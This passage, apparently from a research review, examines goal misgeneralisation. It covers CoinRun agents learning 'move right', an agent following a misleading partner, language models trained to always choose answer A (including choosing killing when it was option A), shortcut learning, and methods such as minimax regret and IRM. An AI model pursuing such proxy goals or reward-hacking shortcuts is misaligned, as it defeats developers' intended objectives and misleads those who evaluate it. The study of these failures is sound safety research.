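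The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which pixels affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

To test whether the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor with that proxy should have stopped at the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. This rules out "go to the wall" as a description of the actor, and "move right" fits better than "reach the end of the level". The actor and critic learned different proxies from the same rewards, so even a critic that correctly valued the coin might not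 have produced an actor that pursued it.

### Telling a wrong goal from a broken agent

Low reward after a change does not show that an agent has the wrong goal, because a confused agent also scores badly. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Any system can be described either as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues reasonably well. The test determines which description makes the system's observed behaviour more probable.

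Let τ be a trajectory, meaning everything the system did and encountered in one run. Let R range over possible goals, written as reward functions, and d over possible devices. The weights η(R) and η(d) say how plausible each one is before anyone observes the system. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the changed environment, it earns low reward and pursuing some goal explains its behaviour better than following some fixed rule. Formally, the second condition is that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories τ that the policy produces. The same calculation shows which goals fit the behaviour best.

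Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent description had the triangle heading for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. The device description had it choosing each move from the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, its path was far more probable under the device description. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 70°F" are about equally simple. A system can count as an agent without planning ahead. AlphaGo's policy network can choose good moves without searching through future positions, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters.

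Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20 × 20 grid.

| Behaviour after the change | Reward | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | High | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal was in training | Low | 0.9999 |
| Wanders randomly unless it meets a memorised path | Low | 0.07 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but the researchers scripted the paths instead of taking them from trained networks. They did not compute the two sums for CoinRun, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The judgement that the CoinRun agent is pursuing a goal is based on watching it play.

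Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They also require the system to still be capable of achieving the intended objective in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do so. Without that condition, an agent that could no longer recognise coins might count as having the wrong goal.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

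Langosco and colleagues built their environments to produce the failure. One of Shah and colleagues' examples arose unintentionally, in an agent that other researchers had trained to learn by watching others. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot left.

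Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have noticed the problem from its past rewards, which were among its inputs. But no partner in its training had ever been wrong, so it had never needed to use those rewards to decide whom to follow. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward than it had by competently following the anti-expert.

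The agent never earned reward for following its partner, but its training included an extra task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

An agent can also cause the change in circumstances itself. In another of the team's games, apples earned reward, monsters reduced it and shields destroyed monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes it often destroyed every monster, then kept picking up shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

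The "training" that led Gopher to ask "What's 6?" consisted only of worked examples in the prompt, which did not change the network's parameters. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had learned to ask at least one question rather than always two, as in the examples. It did this even though the prompt described a system that could evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". After the user supplied the value of 6, Gopher gave the right answer to 6 + 2.

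### Language models that learned the letter A

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun to explain goal misgeneralisation, but a network trained only to play a game is weak evidence about language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a close equivalent of the coin experiment on models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

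One experiment used 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. One group of models trained with the correct answer in a random position, and another trained on the same questions with the correct answer always at A. The models earned reward for choosing the right option and for using the required format. Every reward was correct, but in the second group, solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward.

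On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models kept most of their accuracy. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

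Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. In one problem, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it chose option A when 2 was option D. According to a language model judge, 66% of this model's answers had reasoning that supported the correct solution but a wrong final choice, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, gave a rate of 19%, compared with zero after ordinary training. The exact rate is uncertain, but both measures show that many wrong answers did not come from an inability to solve the problem.

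The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. Since swapping the options changed its answer, the training had not made the model prefer violence.

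Another 200 training steps on shuffled answers fixed some models but not others. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could miss this.

The models are small by current standards, and few real datasets contain a pattern this obvious. The training schedule may also have encouraged the shortcut. The models first learned to answer with a letter alone, then with a letter followed by reasoning, so in both stages they chose an answer before writing any reasoning that could guide it. They learned to write the reasoning first only in the last stage.

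### Is it a goal or just a habit?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". The CoinRun agent runs right and the Qwen model picks A, and the word "habit" seems to describe both behaviours fully. Shah and colleagues use "goal" broadly. For example, they suggest "detect rulers" as the goal of a classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. It would be simpler to say that the classifier relied on the wrong cue.

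*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two tests that psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenters provide the food whether or not it presses. If the animal was pressing to get food, it will press less. In outcome devaluation, the experimenters let the animal eat its fill of that food before giving it access to the lever. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after this treatment, whereas a habit would have persisted. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the outcome does not lose enough of its value, goal-directed behaviour will look like habit.

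The agent with the misleading partner seems to fail the devaluation test. It kept following the partner even though it could observe that doing so now reduced its reward, which suggests it was not following in order to earn reward. But it may have been pursuing "stay with the partner" for its own sake, and nothing had made that outcome less attractive. A devaluation test can show only whether behaviour depends on the particular outcome the experimenter devalued.

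A more useful test for trained networks is to force them off their usual route. A habit links an action to a situation, so it should fail when the situation changes, whereas a system pursuing a goal should find another way to the same outcome. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes an agent that learned a habit. The agent saw a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and had to go to the goal of the same colour. It learned to take a different path for each colour, so it could choose the goal from its location and no longer needed to remember the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, its performance dropped sharply because it could no longer tell which goal was correct.

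The mouse in the cheese maze does better on this test. Every maze has a different layout, so no fixed sequence of turns leads to the corner, yet the mouse gets there. "Go to the corner" predicts its route in mazes it has never seen. The evidence from CoinRun is weaker. An agent following the short rule "move right, and jump or dodge when something is in the way" would also run through a permeable wall, so the wall experiment ruled out one rival goal but not this habit. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end would be more informative.

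"Choose A" is the weakest candidate for a goal. It meets Shah and colleagues' definition, at least for models that could still solve the problems. But a one-line rule predicts the behaviour almost perfectly, and the models did not have to adapt what they did to choose the letter. The experiment is good evidence that correct rewards can teach the wrong thing, but not that language models will pursue it resourcefully.

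*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco's agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region in the upper right. In 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so "its goal is the corner" would be a poor description of this agent. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close, and three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would get there.

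Mini and colleagues also found 11 groups of internal values, or channels, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing one value out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This would be expected if the agent were steering towards a represented location rather than following a stored sequence of turns. The control was only partial, and moving the real cheese worked better. The channels represent the cheese, which is the intended goal, and the researchers did not find a similar representation of the corner.

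Consistent choices are another sign that an agent has a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, like a chess rating. In 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require such consistent preferences, but a network that simply responded more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others would also rank objects consistently.

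None of this evidence comes from an objective test of goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such test is possible, because behavioural measures depend on how the tester defines goals and agents, and internal measures depend on how the tester interprets the network's states. This criticism applies to the agent and device test, because changing the list of devices or their weights can change the result. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer.

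An agent can also miss its goal by acting sensibly on false beliefs about its surroundings, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The agent with the bad partner might have had the intended goal but wrongly "believed" that the partner knew the order. That belief would have had to persist through a long series of penalties, but the published behaviour does not rule it out.

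In practice, the safety risk depends on how much of its competence a system applies to pursuing an unintended goal. The agent that slipped on the ice simply chose the wrong goal. A system that can find new routes to an unintended outcome can do more harm, and blocking its usual route is less likely to stop it.

### Training where the agent does worst

Adding random coins to 2% of the levels worked because the experimenters already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers usually do not know which feature of their training data will mislead a system. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a method that searches for revealing levels automatically. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the result the agent gets:

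G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V is the expected total of discounted rewards, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Ordinary training maximises the average result. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended objective call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that this can happen whenever the share of levels where the two objectives conflict is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

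Minimax regret training adds an adversary, an algorithm that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. The agent learns to make its worst-case regret as small as possible. If it pursues the proxy, the adversary gives it more of the levels where the proxy fails. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is provably within ε of the best possible return in deployment, as long as deployment uses levels the adversary could have chosen. The adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores because an impossible level gives every agent a low score but zero regret.

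The team tested the idea in three grid games: one where the cheese was usually in a corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% revealing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game with 1% revealing levels. The strongest method could edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in every game, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing.

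That version had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate algorithm solved each level to find the best possible score. A more practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. It did badly in Keys and Chests because agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible score on those levels and trained agents on them too little. With the adversary that could edit levels, it did worse than ordinary training.

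The method also assumes that developers can create situations that reveal a wrong goal and can score the model's behavior in them correctly. Both are easy in a grid game. For a language model, the grader would have to be reliable in the unusual cases that the adversary finds, where people are least likely to have checked its scores.

If the training situations never separate the two goals, even perfect scoring cannot ensure that the system learns the right one. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that when two objectives make the same policies optimal throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere, a fully capable agent can achieve perfect training results and still pursue the wrong objective. The lemma establishes only that such an agent exists. How likely training is to produce it depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training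 method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

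## Why does training settle on one goal among the many that fit?

If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the scores carry no information about whether the coin or the end matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns this into a definition. Call the training objective U and a rival objective Ũ. Let S be the set of training distributions, where each distribution σ is a way of generating situations, such as CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every σ in S,

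{policies optimal for U under σ} = {policies optimal for Ũ under σ}

The environment is ambiguous as long as the same policies do best under both objectives, even if the scores differ. For example, U could give 10 points for a coin and Ũ could give 3 points for reaching the end.

Ambiguity between objectives that agree in training is harmless if they also agree everywhere else. The paper's lemma about agents that train perfectly and then pursue the wrong objective, Ũ, therefore requires some possible distribution in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the intended objective, U. The lemma also assumes that the training method doesn't favour one capable agent over another, so it could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training.

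Every real training method favors some of the objectives that fit over others. Gradient descent starts from particular parameters in a particular kind of network and reaches some solutions much more easily than others. This inductive bias determines which objective the network learns.

Training can also fail to correct a proxy when the proxy and the true goal have different sets of optimal policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a level as giving no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, even if the reverse is false. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the cheese, and the proxy is "reach the cheese by the upper route". An agent that pursues the proxy optimally earns full reward. Other optimal policies earn the same reward, so training does not push the agent towards them.

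The same problem occurs in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels from examples. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues (2022) with showing that, across machine learning, several models often do equally well in training and then behave differently on later data, which they called underspecification. Most experiments on how networks resolve the ambiguity come from supervised learning, and they measure which feature of the input a network uses. Which feature a network uses is a simpler question than which goal an agent pursues, but it bears on goals because an agent can pursue coins only if it uses a feature that distinguishes them from walls.

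### A linear example

A model with two inputs is enough to show inductive bias at work. The label s is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The intended feature x₁ equals s and the proxy x₂ equals 3s, so either one identifies the label perfectly. The model's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training minimises half the average squared difference between this output and s. Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give zero error. The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, the weights (0, ⅓) use only the proxy, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

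Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. The error reaches zero at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. When s is 1, the intended feature contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the output and the proxy contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The proxy is three times as large as the intended feature but contributes nine times as much, because its weight is also three times as large.

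When the two features conflict, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model follows the proxy.

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero finds the zero-error pair with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 0.1 for the learned weights, 0.11 for the proxy alone and 1 for the intended feature alone. The starting point also matters, because weights that started at (1, 0) would have had zero error from the beginning and training would have left them there.

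Suppose the designers now randomise the proxy's sign in 2% of cases, which reverses it in 1%. The only weights with zero error are then (1, 0), and gradient descent will eventually reach them. How long this takes depends on the average products of the inputs:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2.94 |
| x₂ | 2.94 | 9 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 9.96 and 0.036, give the speed of learning along two directions in the space of weights. Learning along the fast direction raises both weights, mainly the proxy's. Learning along the other direction is about 280 times slower and shifts weight from the proxy to the intended feature.

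With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to 0.1 and 0.294, and the average squared error falls from 1 to about 0.03. The output for the reversed cases first has the correct sign at about step 163. If reversals were ten times rarer, this would take roughly ten times as long. A developer who watched only the average error could easily stop training too early.

Slow learning of this kind might help explain why some games need a larger share of revealing levels than the 2% that helped in CoinRun. But slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in their game with the cheese on a dish, the agents became only slightly more robust.

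The toy case leaves out a great deal. It supplies the two features, whereas a network has to extract them from pixels or text. The factor of 3 represents everything that might make a feature prominent. The model is also too simple to memorise the reversed cases as exceptions, which a large network can do. Finally, the model's behaviour does not affect its data, whereas a reinforcement learning agent that always runs right will rarely discover that a coin on the left would have earned it points.

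### Simple features

One explanation for why neural networks work well on new data is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that this tendency can also make a network ignore nearly everything useful in its input. (This is a different Shah from the one behind *Goal Misgeneralization*.)

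They first defined a feature as simpler if a classifier that uses only that feature needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary to do as well as possible. A feature can be drawn as a number line with the examples of two classes marked on it. One cut separates the classes if all the examples of one lie to the left of the other, but it takes four cuts if the classes alternate in five bands.

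The team then built datasets with one simple feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroyed its connection with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once didn't change the networks' accuracy, even in a dataset with 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

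Image networks did the same when trained on pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

In the examples so far, the simple feature fit the training data as well as the others. In another dataset it could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features could predict it perfectly. The networks still did not use the seven-band features, and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, apparently because they had memorised most of the exceptions. In the linear example, training on the exceptions eventually corrected the model, but here it did not, and searching over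 settings of the training algorithm did not help either.

The complex features have no influence on these networks' output, so a network is just as confident when those features contradict the simple one as when they agree with it. Combining several networks, or training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did not fix this.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers test simplicity bias on partly synthetic data, where they can decide what the features are. It is hard to count the cuts needed to recognise a coin, and harder still to count those needed to recognise helpfulness.

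The bias also depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the test with collages of digits and photographs, and changed only the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with the standard activation function, ReLU, relied mostly on the digits. Specially learned activation functions could shift the reliance towards either the digits or the photographs. With enough training, however, the model still came to rely mainly on simple features.

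### Availability and predictivity

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than a simple boundary, such as filling most of an image or appearing in many places. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's terms, a shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the intended one.

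They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature, and mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. The intended feature was right 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal, as the factor of 3 does in the linear example. They could also make a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the network would have to undo.

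Since the shortcut carries some real information, even an ideal classifier might use it a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance on it

When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that feature even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature.

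Linear models had almost none of this bias in these experiments, unlike in the toy example, because each feature had its own errors. One combination of weights was therefore best, and a linear model could find it whatever the scale of the inputs. In the toy example the features were perfectly redundant, so no combination was best and scale determined which one the model learned. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias even when the features were not perfectly redundant.

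The team also derived how the two properties trade off, for a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units and under several approximations. Let a₁ and a₂ be the availabilities of two features. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their predictive strengths, where a feature that is right 90% of the time has strength 1.28 and one that is right 85% of the time has strength 1.04. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

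a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

By this formula, a proxy that is right 85% of the time outweighs an intended feature that is right 90% of the time once the proxy is about 1.24 times as available. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure used in the proof, which suggests that the bias could be small in the idealised network.

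Hermann and colleagues found the bias in image classifiers. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive of the label. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The kind of bird was 99% predictive of the label throughout. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with a background that didn't match fell sharply, and far more steeply than an ideal classifier's. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved the results.

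Langosco and colleagues similarly suggested that a proxy goal will tend to be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because it uses simpler features or because it is denser, meaning that progress towards it occurs more often. Their analogy is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. In the maze where colour and shape conflicted, their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials. Colour may be more available to such a network than shape, but this is a guess because the researchers did not vary the availability of either.

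### Tests on language models

Unlike these networks, a language model starts fine-tuning from pretrained parameters rather than random ones. In the linear example, a model that started at (1, 0) would have kept the intended feature. Pretraining might similarly give a language model a good representation of what its developers want before they reward anything, or it might make some shortcuts easier to use.

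*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why language models take shortcuts in reasoning, but it does not settle this question. It defines a feature's "optimization complexity" as the smallest number of examples from which training can learn it to a given accuracy, starting from random parameters. It assumes that shortcuts have much lower complexity than genuine chains of reasoning. This assumption is plausible for shortcuts such as relying on the position of an answer, but it is the claim that an experiment would need to establish. The measure may also rank features differently from fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained parameters.

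*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closest to directly testing availability in a language model. It studies when models that learn facts in one language can use them in another. A model that ties a fact too closely to the language of its training text will fail to do this. The researchers trained two models on the same examples, split into single characters. The first received both languages in lower case, so it had to read many characters to identify the language. The second received one language in upper case and the other in lower case, so it could identify the language from a single character. The first model consistently transferred facts better. Making the unwanted feature, language, harder to extract reduced its influence, just as shrinking the background did for images of birds.

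Other experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can teach shortcuts along with the task. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) examined three instruction-tuned models on four classification benchmarks. They subtracted each model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and used a singular value decomposition to split the change into components, ordered from largest to smallest. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, discarding the smallest components shrank the performance gap caused by shortcuts by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

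This is unexpected given the linear example, where the proxy accounted for most of the change in the weights. One possible explanation is that pretraining had already made the intended features more available than the shortcuts. The paper describes its evidence about where shortcuts lie as preliminary.

Fine-tuned models sometimes depend little on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) describes language models that predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. When the researchers removed or altered a shortcut feature, models with only the final part of the network trained almost never changed their predictions. Models with all their parameters trained did so slightly more often. The highest rate the researchers highlight is 11%, for a Qwen model on one dataset, compared with zero when they trained only its final part. A plausible reason for the difference is that training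 fewer parameters leaves more of the pretrained model's features unchanged.

A shortcut can also mislead researchers. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported experiments in which a few good examples seemed to undo this damage almost immediately, but most of the apparent recovery was an artefact of response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. It would therefore have been wrong to describe the first result as the model relearning good values, although that was one of several descriptions that fitted the data.

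### Invariance across environments

Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average error. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that pooling throws away useful information. Their example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the network learns the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. But suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90% in another. The share on grass differs between the countries but the shape of a cow doesn't, and pooling the photographs hides this difference.

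Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features whose relationship with the label stays the same. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, such as one country's photographs. The method solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

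The constraint means that giving any environment its own classifier on top of the shared features would not reduce the error there. For common measures of error, this means the average label for a given value of Φ must be the same in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that includes the grass violates the constraint because grass is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in the other.

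Solving this exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. If changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there, and the second term penalises it. λ determines how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

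The IRM test used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Whether the digit was below five predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The colour did so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training therefore does best by following the colour, which makes it wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. The ideal IRM solution uses the digit and is right 75% of the time everywhere. An invariant in this sense can be imperfect, as long as it is equally reliable in each environment.

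But if the colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, it would have satisfied the constraint as well as the digit did, and IRM would have used it because it also reduces the error. A proxy that holds in every training environment counts as invariant. Examples include the coin's place at the end of every CoinRun level and a grader's approval, which all rewarded episodes share.

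*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such proxies "spurious invariant features" and adds a principle to filter them out of the features IRM finds. If the proxy and the intended feature fit the training data equally well, any such filter must separate them by something other than fit. The filter is then a deliberately chosen inductive bias, and it will help only if the intended feature has the property it favours.

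IRM can fail even with proxies that do vary. The data has to be divided by a circumstance that changes the proxy, because two random halves of a dataset do not count as different environments. IRM also needs enough environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that in a linear setting the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than features that vary between them. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the ideal one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more varying features than environments.

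They proved a worse result for nonlinear models. There is a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and is almost identical to the ideal one on the training data, but behaves like the result of ordinary training when the environment changes enough. If the change reverses the proxy's relationship with the label, that predictor is wrong almost every time. Like the lemma on ambiguous objectives, the proof shows only that such a solution exists. It doesn't show that training will find it.

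The simplified form of IRM behind the practical algorithm can also make the colour's influence more harmful than ordinary training does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In one case, the digit bit matched the label 90% of the time, and the colour bit matched it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When tested where the colour bit matched the label only 10% of the time, the exact version of IRM had an error of 0.18, ordinary training had 0.28, and the simplified form had 0.38. All three made the same yes-or-no predictions, so the higher errors reflect misplaced confidence.

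Kamath and colleagues also cite tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with current networks and varied copies of the training images, matched the best results of specialised methods. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, an extension of IRM that uses additional information about the examples to learn how to divide them into environments, so nobody has to label the environments by hand. ZIN still needs data in which the proxy's reliability varies.

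When a proxy never fails in training, developers need a signal that the labels do not contain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) adds one for Waterbirds, based on how much the network's internal processing relies on the background. This corrected the shortcut even when the background predicted every training label perfectly, and the network could still detect the background afterwards. The researchers also had an AI agent look for shortcuts in a system that classifies chest X-rays, then corrected those it found. In each case, a person or an AI agent had to identify the unwanted feature before training could act on it, which is easy for the background of a photograph because people already have a word for it.

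## Do the categories a network learns match human words?

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then found that it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This result is not enough to conclude that the agent had learned "yellow" and not "line", because each word covers many objects and the test used only one yellow object and one line. An agent that seeks yellow things should ignore a green line, while an agent that seeks lines should go for a line of any colour.

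### What the maze agents detected

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what the agents were looking for. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. So they built a smaller maze with objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. The first agent they trained there still preferred the gem.

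A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point.

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

On a black background, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. If it relies on the green channel, it can't see a red line, so it heads for the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour to shape. But a green line is as bright as the gem in that channel.

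The experiments fit this account fairly well. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. Another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. But one agent liked the green line best and the gem least, so it may have learned something about shape.

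The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the selection of training levels. The same procedure therefore produced agents with different categories.

For an agent that relies on the green channel, the category is whatever is bright in that channel, which includes green, yellow, cyan and white objects. Neither "yellow" nor "line" fits this group, and English has no ordinary colour word for it. People can describe it only because Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested colours that the original experiment left out. A goal can therefore lack a human name because nobody has examined it closely enough to name it.

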